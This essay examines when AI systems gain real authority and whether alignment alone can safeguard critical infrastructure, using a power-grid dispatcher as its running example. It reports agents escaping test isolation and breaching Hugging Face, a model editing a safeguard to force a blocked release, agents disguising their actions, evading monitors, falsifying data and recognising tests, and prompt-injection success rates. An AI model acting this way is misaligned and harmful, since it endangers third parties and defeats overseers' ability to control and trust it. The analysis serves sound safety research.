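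The remaining test is whether the system can widen its own mandate. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to perform a task from the authority to break it into parts, start new tasks, and reorganise how people and AI work together. An agent that can reorganise this work may be able to change the limits on everything else. Hsu and colleagues rank twelve kinds of action by reversibility and consequence, placing changing permissions and creating other agents at the least reversible and most consequential end, beyond moving money. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that permissions expire and that an agent passing work to another never pass on more permission than the person or institution behind it intended to grant.

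Whether authority is ultimate depends mostly on whether it can be revoked. Scope determines what the authority covers, and reversibility determines how much permanent damage the system can do before anyone removes it. If the system can widen its mandate, a favourable result on the other tests may not last. Even a revocable system can make a final decision in a particular case, such as cutting the power to a patient's ventilator, because a regulator who removes the system the next morning cannot undo the harm.

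### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier divided AI systems into oracles, genies and sovereigns in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a summary written for an online reading group, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives.

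An oracle corresponds to the advice step. A genie is close to action after approval, except that the operator gives a command before the AI has made a plan instead of approving the plan afterward. An operator who tells a genie to relieve the northern line has not agreed to cut off a village to do it. Bostrom's genie could have a preview function that describes what it will do before it acts, which would bring it closer to the approval step.

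Bostrom's term "sovereign" covers both of the remaining steps, because it describes how much an AI does on its own initiative and leaves open whether anyone could remove it. According to the reading group's notes, an AI with an ordinary office job would be a sovereign, and one participant suggests automated trading systems and self-driving cars as present-day examples. The owner of a self-driving car can take it off the road, so the car does not have ultimate authority.

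Bostrom was mainly interested in different ways of controlling a superintelligent AI. He thought the line between genies and sovereigns was thin and that each type could more or less emulate the others. An oracle could run a grid if its users kept asking what to do next and always followed its answers. He also thought the safest type was less obvious than it seems, partly because an obedient AI may depend on a single person's commands.

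The reading group's notes question the value of previews, because a genie that misunderstands what its user values may not know which consequences to mention. A dispatcher AI might describe its plan accurately but leave out the loss of power to a pumping station because it doesn't know that anyone would mind. The operator's approval would then be a weak check, however carefully she read the plan.

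### Shu and Wei's model of control

Shu and Wei, whose strict limits on AI appeared at the start of the argument, try to describe the movement of control mathematically. They treat each person, institution or AI system that makes decisions as a node, and give it a "decision-energy density":

decision-energy density = rate × impact × reach

The rate is how many decisions the node makes in a given time. Impact is the average size of their effects, and reach is the number of processes or places in which each decision takes effect. Shu and Wei then define control mass:

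control mass = decision-energy density × φ

Here φ (phi) is the share of the node's decisions that can change things without anyone outside the node substantively reversing them. The node with the largest control mass is the "sovereignty node", the effective centre of control.

Suppose a dispatcher AI makes 1,000 decisions a day, each with an impact of 2 on some agreed scale and a reach of 5 substations. Its decision-energy density is 10,000. If operators properly review every decision and can reverse it, φ is 0 and so is the AI's control mass. If 30 per cent take effect without real review, φ is 0.3 and the control mass is 3,000. The measure therefore captures a gain in the AI's control even though neither the model nor its official role has changed.

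However, the measure gives too much weight to frequent decisions. Suppose a regulator has removed a dispatcher AI once in ten years. Even if that decision had an impact of one million, with a reach and φ of 1, the regulator's control mass would be about 274 per day. The formula would rank the AI above the body that can dismiss it. A larger figure for impact would reverse the ranking, but Shu and Wei give no units for impact, so the ranking depends on the number someone chooses. They admit that decision-energy is an analytical concept and that the model needs calibrating for particular sectors. More fundamentally, a power can be decisive even when it is unused, as the kind master's is in Pettit's theory of freedom.

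In the model, Shu and Wei restate their three limits on AI as formal boundaries:

- Irreversible decisions: φ must be 0 for an AI on every decision that would be very costly to reverse. Their examples include using force, shutting down critical infrastructure and selling off high-value assets.
- Critical resources: the ban on direct AI control also covers computing clusters and capital accounts.
- Self-expansion: an AI's authority to increase its own capacity, permissions or copies may grow only at a small rate, ε (epsilon), unless someone outside approves more.

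These boundaries overlap with the tests of reversibility, scope and mandate. None directly requires that people be able to revoke an AI's authority over ordinary, reversible decisions.

#### Many small risks

Part of the case for the boundaries is that rare errors add up. If an AI takes N actions, each with probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, then

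probability of at least one loss = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a system takes a million actions, each with a one-in-a-million risk of causing a loss, the chance that none causes a loss is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one loss is therefore about 63 per cent. A system that takes one action per second reaches a million in less than twelve days.

Shu and Wei assume that the actions are independent given the state of the system. This may be wrong for a single AI model, because the same flaw can affect many decisions. In the extreme case, either all one million actions cause a loss or none does. The chance of any loss is then only one in a million, but a million losses would happen together. The expected number of losses is still one, the same as if the actions were independent.

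The formula also applies to people. If human operators took the same million actions and caused a loss once in every 100,000, they would almost certainly cause at least one loss. This is a good reason to take fewer irreversible actions and to check them more carefully. It is a reason to prefer human decision-makers only if they make fewer errors than the AI, or take fewer dangerous actions because they are slower.

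#### The boundary stabilization theorem

Shu and Wei's main result, a "boundary stabilization theorem", is that if all three boundaries hold at all times, every AI node's control mass has an upper limit below the control mass of the highest-authority human-governed institution. The sovereignty node therefore remains human.

According to the proof, the boundary on irreversible decisions caps the AI's impact, the boundary on resources caps its reach, and the boundary on self-expansion stops its rate and permissions from growing recursively. Human institutions keep control because the AI needs their approval to take irreversible actions, obtain critical resources or expand in any way.

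A cap on the AI's control mass would not establish the inequality, because the proof includes no calculation of the human institution's control mass and does not show that the cap is lower. In a hypothetical case, an AI at a power company corrects 10,000 bills a day, each correction has an impact and reach of 1, and all of them take effect without review. Its control mass is 10,000. The company's board makes two decisions a day, each with an impact of 100, a reach of 10 and a φ of 1, so its control mass is 2,000. The billing AI respects all three boundaries, yet its control mass is five times the board's.

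The proof does not establish the cap either. In Shu and Wei's own growth equation, an AI's decision rate rises in every period in which it has computing capacity to use, and its owners may keep supplying that capacity. A limit on the speed of self-expansion also does not limit the total, since an AI that may give itself one new permission a month could have 120 more after ten years.

The theorem can be read more charitably as covering only control mass in "sovereignty-relevant" areas, since the proof shifts to this from total control mass. The billing AI would then not matter, but the theorem would amount to little more than the claim that people control irreversible decisions if only people may authorise them. This is because the boundary on irreversible decisions already sets the AI's φ to 0 for those decisions, and the boundary on resources already prevents it from controlling critical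 resources.

That can still be a sensible design goal, since an engineer could pursue it without proving that the AI is always right. But the boundaries are hard to keep in place. Shu and Wei describe how an organisation might automate recommendations, then low-risk actions, then exceptions, and finally the granting of credentials, with a good practical reason each time. They also warn about people who merely approve a machine's decisions under time pressure. The theorem assumes that the boundaries always hold, so it does not address the gradual erosion that worries them.

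### Relays, load shedding and trusted advisers

A protective relay acts before a human could intervene, but it does not do badly on any of the four tests. It usually affects only a small part of the network, and operators can restore the line after a crew repairs it. Engineers can remove the relay or change its threshold, and the relay cannot change the threshold itself. People therefore control the relay before and after it acts. They can control an automatic air-defence gun in the same way, though its mistakes may kill people.

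Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe four modes of human oversight for critical infrastructure:

- Out of the loop: the system acts without routine human involvement.
- On the loop: a person supervises and can interrupt.
- In the loop: a person must approve the action.
- In command: people set the goals, limits and conditions for escalation.

They accept full automation for balancing loads within milliseconds and stopping electrical failures from spreading, provided the system has predefined safety constraints and a fallback. An organisation can combine the modes, so engineers can be in command of a relay's settings but out of the loop when it trips.

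If an AI model replaced the relay, Shu and Wei's boundaries would forbid it because it would directly control energy equipment, even if engineers kept all their power to adjust or remove it. The boundaries allow a conventional relay only because it is not AI. The four tests seem more useful here, because they depend on how much authority a device has. Still, Shu and Wei have reason to be cautious, because an engineer can usually predict a simple relay's response from its settings, while a learned model may react unexpectedly to an unfamiliar surge. Something outside the model therefore needs to enforce its limits.

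Automatic load shedding is a harder case because it distributes harm. When generators cannot meet demand, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to prevent a wider collapse. In a simple system, officials set the order in advance, and the equipment decides only when to start and how far down the list to go. An AI that chose among the districts on the list would also be judging whose losses matter most, though officials could still exclude hospitals and replace the AI. If the AI could edit those exclusions, it could widen its own mandate.

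All three arrangements might disconnect customers equally fast, so speed does not explain the difference in authority. The need for speed is a good reason to automate the disconnection, but not to let the AI write the list, which officials can do months earlier at an ordinary meeting. Speed also matters less once the grid is stable. Sharma and Pursiainen would require human approval for restoring and reconfiguring service, because errors at that stage could cause major harm.

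An AI whose advice people always accept has the least formal authority of the three, but it may have the most influence. Hsu and colleagues classify agents by what happens in practice. They would move a bank's agent from T2, where people approve every important action, to T3, where the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain, if the approval logs consistently showed that people approved its actions reflexively.

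Operators may accept every proposal because the advice is good and they have checked it, so a perfect acceptance rate does not prove that approval is reflexive. Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and inserting harmless but incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. An operator who accepts a thousand sound plans is still making the decisions if she rejects the planted bad one. If she accepts that one too, through fatigue, trust or lack of time, the adviser is in effect making the decisions.

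Even then, the adviser does not have ultimate authority if the company can cancel its contract and carry on. It comes closer if the company dismisses its planners, scraps its older software and lets the network become too complex to run without the AI. The company might do all this without deciding to hand over control. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that humanity's dependence on AI becomes permanent disempowerment only if people lose both meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it.

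There is no sharp line between a disruptive withdrawal and an impossible one. If replacing the adviser would cause a week of rolling blackouts, the regulator might accept that after a disaster, but not after a moderately bad decision about which district should lose power. The adviser's authority would be revocable for its worst mistakes and close to ultimate for the rest. The company could make withdrawal easier by running the grid without the AI for one day each month, which would keep its staff in practice and show how much they still depended on the AI.

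## Can alignment be the only safeguard?

A power company that has dismissed its planners and scrapped its old software has little choice but to trust its dispatcher AI, so its customers depend on that AI's alignment. Better alignment would make the company safer, but it is less clear that alignment could be good enough, and well enough proven, to replace protections that still work when the AI fails.

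The argument that it cannot, at least for now, makes five claims:

1. Alignment can fail.
2. Present tests cannot show that it fails rarely enough for systems a society depends on.
3. A well-aligned model can still make mistakes, act on false data or come under an attacker's control.
4. A model can be aligned with one party and work against another.
5. Safeguards outside the model would prevent some of the resulting harm.

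The argument against relying on alignment alone assumes that safeguards outside the model can help, though people often leave this unstated. If such safeguards couldn't help, a company would have to either rely on alignment alone or not use the model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of data. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. It had also left out many of the protections it gives customers, because the test was supposed to measure what the models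 could do.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another on a message board, gained access to the internet and searched other companies' systems for anything useful. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

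The agents already knew how to produce the flags, but they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so some of their finer classifications are rough.

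The agents' behaviour can be explained without any ill will towards Hugging Face. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that badly specified objectives and unexpected generalisation can produce dangerous behaviour without malevolence, and these agents kept pursuing a passing score after they had run out of legitimate methods. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One agent held back for this reason until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Others read the same message board and refused to take part. Since agents in the same test reacted so differently, it makes more sense to ask how often a model stays within its limits than whether it is aligned.

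Because OpenAI had removed many of the protections that normally surround the model, the incident is poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way, but better evidence about relying on alignment alone. OpenAI later built a test of the same tendency and found that attacks on infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

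The same issue arose in a smaller case, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks for cybersecurity exercises. Across 122 runs with seven models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside the exercise. According to OpenAI, AISI had turned on live internet access and switched off the model's cyber filters, and the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet.

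The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. He notes that most of the reported incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. He is probably right that the attacks were unsurprising, which supports the case for outside safeguards. If such attacks are predictable once someone removes the network barrier and the filters, then people had been relying on both of these as well as on alignment.

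### What better training achieved

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI placed an off-limits target, or honeypot, beside some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. In another, OpenAI checked whether the agent tried to get around a second model that had just refused to approve a command.

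| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the off-limits target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round the second model's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way after a warning or denied access | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Took a seriously objectionable action in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI chose many of these situations to provoke failures and ran most of the tests without its usual outside protections, so the rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour. The improvement is still substantial. OpenAI wrote the tests on refusals and warnings after finishing Astra's training, and says it did not build training exercises around honeypots of this kind. Astra therefore seems to have applied what it learned to unfamiliar situations, as a defender of alignment would hope.

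The remaining failures are a concern for a power company, though. In one of the replayed coding tasks, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes to a live service. A safeguard blocked the release, so Astra modified the safeguard to make an exception and tried again. A dispatcher AI that treated an engineer's lock on a breaker the same way could electrocute a repair crew.

AISI's own tests of Astra, which the system card also reports, were less reassuring. AISI simulated hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions left open whether it could use the internet. Instructions that ruled this out more explicitly cut the rate about thirtyfold, to 2 of 500 runs.

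AISI later reported that Astra carries out this kind of unsanctioned activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models do, while OpenAI's own tests generally rate Astra as better behaved. Astra's greater skill may explain some of the difference, since a test can only record attacks that a model is able to carry out. But a company choosing the safer model between Astra and an earlier one would reach a different conclusion depending on whose tests it used.

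### How much a clean record proves

OpenAI acknowledges that the absence of attacks on its honeypot does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. A clean record is weak evidence against rare failures. A model that fails with probability p on each independent trial has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n trials in a row, by the same arithmetic that Shu and Wei apply to many small risks. That chance falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds roughly 3/n, so after 300 clean trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the model fails less than about once in 100.

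In one of its largest tests, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had each model redo the last step in a simulation. OpenAI's monitor found no actions in the most severe category, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor missed nothing, the true rate could still be about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a dispatcher AI making 1,000 decisions a day would take such an action about 20 times a year.

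Suppose a regulator wanted 95 per cent confidence that the dispatcher would fail less than once in ten years. The AI makes 3.65 million decisions in that time, so the regulator would need about 11 million trials without a failure. A single failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 17 million. After a major update to the model, the earlier trials might no longer count, because they tested a different system.

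Testers can use fewer trials if they choose situations that are more likely to provoke a failure than normal operation, as engineers do in stress tests. If failures are a thousand times more likely in those situations, about 11,000 clean trials would be enough. But justifying that figure of a thousand requires a good understanding of how failures arise, and developers are still discovering new kinds of failure in advanced models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks produced failures that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited use.

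A power grid is also hard to test fully, because its most dangerous days combine several unusual events. A storm may arrive while a sensor is faulty and a crew is working on the line that would normally carry the extra load. Testers can stage any combination they think of, but there are very many possible combinations.

It would be unfair to require an AI to prove itself in 11 million trials, since no human operator has done so or could. But power companies don't make a human operator the only safeguard. They back up operators with relays, alarms and supervisors because they know that operators will sometimes be wrong, so treating an AI equally would mean giving it similar backup.

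How much proof of alignment it is reasonable to require also depends on the possible losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, they put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years at 21.5 per cent if companies and governments added no new protections, and above 10 per cent with practical protections in place. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These figures are opinions rather than measured frequencies, and they cover deliberate misuse as well as misalignment. But they suggest that many specialists would want strong evidence before a society removed a layer of protection.

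### Tests that a model can recognise

These calculations all assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Astra shortly before its release, and OpenAI includes the findings in the system card. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 50.6 per cent of samples. Apollo had only three days to examine the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

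Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. The tests it recognises then give no information about how it behaves at other times. If it recognised half of all tests at random, the regulator would need 22 million clean trials instead of 11 million. The problem is much worse if the model mainly recognises the tests that matter, which could happen because testers have to stage temptations and emergencies, and the model may be able to tell. If it recognised every test that contained a temptation, it could pass any number of them and still fail often in a control room.

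OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by replaying real tasks. When it asked another model to pick the genuine record from a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 per cent of its records, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 2.8 per cent. On tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that Astra's improvement did not come only from behaving better when it suspected a test.

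However, the check catches only suspicions that the model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company has seen no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary text. Even so, a regulator cannot treat the absence of a written suspicion as proof that the model mistook the test for real use.

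A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it is correct about this, its 60 attacks in 499 runs are weak evidence of what it would do to real companies. AISI had not established whether this was the case, and it notes that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted bounds. A dispatcher AI that made this mistake might treat a real blackout as a drill.

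### Mistakes, false data and attackers

Even a perfectly aligned model can do the wrong thing if its information is false. Suppose a damaged sensor shows a power line carrying half its actual load. An AI dispatcher whose only goal is to keep the town supplied would send more current through the line because it appears to have spare capacity. An honest and careful human operator might do the same. A relay with its own sensor would cut the line before it burned, because the relay does not use the false reading.

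Attackers can give the model false information or new instructions. In a prompt injection, someone hides commands in material that the model reads while working, such as an email or a supplier's manual. OpenAI trained Astra against such attacks, and in the company's own tests the model resisted them 99.79 per cent of the time, up from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a security company, used 1,810 selected attacks and let the attacker try each scenario up to 15 times. It estimated that at least one attempt succeeded in 8.5 per cent of scenarios, compared with 27.0 per cent for the older model.

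These are large improvements, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.21 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, then 1,000 attempts give about an 88 per cent chance that at least one works. Real attackers may succeed more often because they learn from their failures, or less often because somebody notices them. Noticing them requires a safeguard outside the model, since a model that has accepted an attacker's instructions can't be relied on to report the attack.

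#### Aligned with whom?

Alignment is always alignment with someone. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) defines it as conformity to intended human goals, professional norms and regulatory constraints, and these can conflict. In a shortage, a power company may legitimately want to keep a smelter running because its contract has heavy penalties. The regulator may want homes to stay warm, and a neighbouring region may want the electricity it was promised. A dispatcher AI that did exactly what the company intended would be well aligned from the company's point of view, even if it left people in the neighbouring region without power.

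A model's training also reflects its developer's intentions. OpenAI, for instance, trains its models to follow its Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave. A power company that buys such a model gets a system whose principles another company wrote and can revise. Those principles may be good, and may protect the public from a reckless power company. But training cannot settle whose intentions should prevail when legitimate ones conflict. A rule that no software may disconnect a hospital settles a small part of that question in advance, and it works whichever party's intentions the model follows.

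### Two safeguards and a shared cause

A second safeguard can help a great deal, as some assumed figures show. Suppose that a model's alignment fails once in every 100 dangerous situations, and that a separate protection also fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 time in 10,000. Two rather mediocre safeguards are then a hundred times better than one.

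Real safeguards are open to common-cause failure, because they often share a power supply, a software library or a maintenance crew. The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for this. It uses β (beta) for the share of each safeguard's failures that come from the common cause, and p for each safeguard's total chance of failing:

probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers the shared cause, which disables both safeguards at once. The other term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If β is 10 per cent, the result is

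0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081

or about 1 in 925. A shared cause behind only a tenth of the failures therefore makes the pair almost eleven times less reliable than the simple multiplication suggests.

| Arrangement, each safeguard failing 1 time in 100 | Chance that all fail together |
|---|---|
| One safeguard | 1 in 100 |
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two, with 10% of failures shared | 1 in 925 |
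| Three, with 10% of failures shared by all | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, with 1% of failures shared | About 1 in 5,000 |

A third safeguard with the same weakness adds almost nothing, while reducing the shared weakness makes the pair about five times safer. The figures also support alignment, since a single model that failed only 1 time in 1,000 would be slightly safer than the pair with a 10 per cent shared cause. A company that could prove its model was that good might reasonably spend money on alignment before buying a second-rate backup. It would still gain from a good backup, and a power company can test a breaker far more easily than a model's intentions.

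In the Hugging Face incident, one gap in coverage removed several safeguards that would normally count as separate layers. OpenAI had filters, standard instructions and a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not extended them to these internal tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

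People missed warnings too. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who may stop a run. It has also built network controls meant to hold even after an agent has compromised one supporting service, in an attempt to reduce β.

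The model can also be what causes several safeguards to fail together. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the agent transcripts it evaluated, the agent had at some point disguised what it was doing, though always on a small scale. A monitor that relied on those transcripts would have worked less well just when the agent misbehaved. Using a copy of the same model as the monitor carries a similar risk, because both copies may have the same blind spot. The problem grows when many companies depend on one model.

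### When the system works around its limits

The beta-factor formula suits pumps and valves, but a capable agent may look for weaknesses in the other safeguards. OpenAI had tested the isolation around its agents before July, but they still got out. The company now rates Astra as able to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to.

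A serious objection to outside safeguards is that a system far more capable than the people who designed its limits may defeat any limit they set, leaving everyone's safety dependent on its alignment after all. OpenAI partly shares this view. For large-scale releases, it calls the model's underlying alignment the main means of avoiding harm and adds, "There is no substitute for this." It values monitoring mostly for the information it provides, but also as an additional layer of protection.

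The objection shows that alignment is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. A society would be foolish to connect a hostile system to its grid and rely on limits to contain it. But a limit that fails against a determined opponent can still stop an honest mistake, a false reading or an agent that gives up when refused. Most of the failures in OpenAI's tests look more like excessive persistence than a planned revolt.

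Outside limits also differ in how much they depend on outsmarting the system. A model may outwit a monitor that reads its reasoning as the model improves. A physical interlock that no software command can reset is much less vulnerable to this, as is a decision not to connect the model to the breakers. As models improve, companies should therefore rely less on limits that a model could talk or program its way around, and more on limits it cannot reach.

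Sienicki and Sienicki describe the underlying problem as a gap between two quantities:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control for people's combined ability to understand, restrain and interrupt them. There is no agreed way to measure either, so the formula is only shorthand. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control has become inadequate, because the existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. Applying the objection to a particular grid would require examining what the AI there could reach.

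If no outside limit could hold a certain system, the sensible response would be not to connect it to the grid. The objection gives no reason to connect the system and rely on alignment alone, since alignment would be just as hard to prove as before, and a mistake about it would now be impossible to correct.

Outside safeguards also have drawbacks. A relay can cut off a healthy line, and a monitor can halt useful work over a false alarm. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. A research company can usually tolerate that interruption, but in a power grid a pause can cause a blackout, so engineers would need to design a safe condition for the equipment to fall back to.

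#### What would have to change

Saparning proposes that regulators approve an AI system for a high-risk use only if it reaches separate minimum scores for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. A high alignment score could not make up for a faulty shutdown mechanism. Where lives or critical infrastructure are at stake, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to clear the minimum. The rule is sound, but it requires scoring alignment with an honest margin of error, which at present would be very wide.

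Safety cases offer a less mechanical approach. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for developers to explain why their most advanced systems are safe enough. A safety case for the dispatcher AI would have to list each way the AI could black out the town, the protection against that failure and the evidence that the protection works. Reviewers could then see whether two protections relied on the same assumption, and whether alignment was the only protection against every failure listed.

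Better science could make such a case stronger. Researchers might learn to inspect a model's internal workings well enough to rule out certain kinds of misbehaviour, or to build tests that no model could distinguish from real use. The claims that alignment can fail and that tests cannot bound the failures might then be much weaker. But these advances would not help the dispatcher with a broken sensor, or settle whether the smelter or the neighbouring region should get the electricity.

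## When human control is real and when it is only formal

A human operator can act as a safeguard because a flaw in the AI's training does not affect her judgement. If the AI proposes to send power through a damaged line, she can refuse. But this safeguard fails if she approves whatever appears on her screen.

Thapa and colleagues warn that nominal authority may not amount to effective control during an incident. For an operator in a control room, effective human control depends on five conditions:

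- Knowledge: she knows which decisions the company has delegated to the AI, within what limits, and what the AI is doing now.
- Time: she can examine a decision before it takes effect, or at least before its effects become permanent.
- Competence: she has the training and recent practice to recognise a bad decision and make a better one.
- Power to stop: she can halt the system, and the town can bear the consequences if she does.
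- Matching responsibility: the people who answer for a decision are the people who could have changed it.

Human control is only formal when an operator has a working off switch but doesn't know what the AI is doing, or when an expert fully understands the AI's actions but doesn't hear about them until the next morning. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies the ways that people's dealings with agents go wrong. The failures it covers include agents that hand back control only after consequential actions have begun or finished, and agents that carry on after the user has tried to interrupt them.

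The condition about responsibility is partly a matter of fairness. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure although she had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. The condition also matters for safety, because a company that can blame its operator has less reason to give her the time and information she needs.

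### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which many people endorsed the principle before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to provide one. They deny that being "in the loop" is enough, since a person whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop and controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions:

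- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, and would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking requires more than a good record. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A dispatcher AI that has never cut off the hospital might be making the same kind of mistake if it spares the hospital only because it is one of the largest customers. If the hospital moved some of its wards to a smaller building, the AI might disconnect them.

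*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on later work that separates a person's immediate intentions from her more distant reasons, and notes that a system can follow the intentions perfectly while failing to follow the reasons. For example, an AI could relieve the northern line exactly as the operator asked every time, and by doing so defeat the company's policy of sharing power cuts fairly between districts.

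Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent and means well. Suppose the vendor's engineers know the dispatcher AI is unreliable in ice storms but assume the control room will take over during one. The control room staff know they are responsible for the grid but believe the AI can handle ice storms. Then nobody both understands the limitation and feels responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

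The theory allows control from a distance. A protective relay can be under meaningful human control because it responds to the reasons of the engineers who set it, even though nobody approves its individual actions. However, neither of the theory's two conditions, tracking and tracing, directly requires that anyone be able to stop the system. A dispatcher AI that nobody could remove might respond perfectly to the reasons of the people in its region, and its designer might understand it and accept responsibility for it. This case is consistent with the theory, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not claim that the two conditions are sufficient. But a regulator who checked only those conditions could approve a system with ultimate authority.

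*Meaningful human control* (2021) notes that tracking and tracing still lacked general properties that engineers could build into a system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for psychological research into whether people are able and motivated to do their part when a system requires it. Experiments on people who review AI output have produced some discouraging results.

### What reviewers miss

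Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Aviation researchers described it first, but some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

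| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. This shows how strongly a plausible suggestion can sway an expert who could otherwise have judged correctly. The figures don't predict how many mistakes radiologists make in ordinary work, because a hospital would probably soon stop using a product with this error rate.

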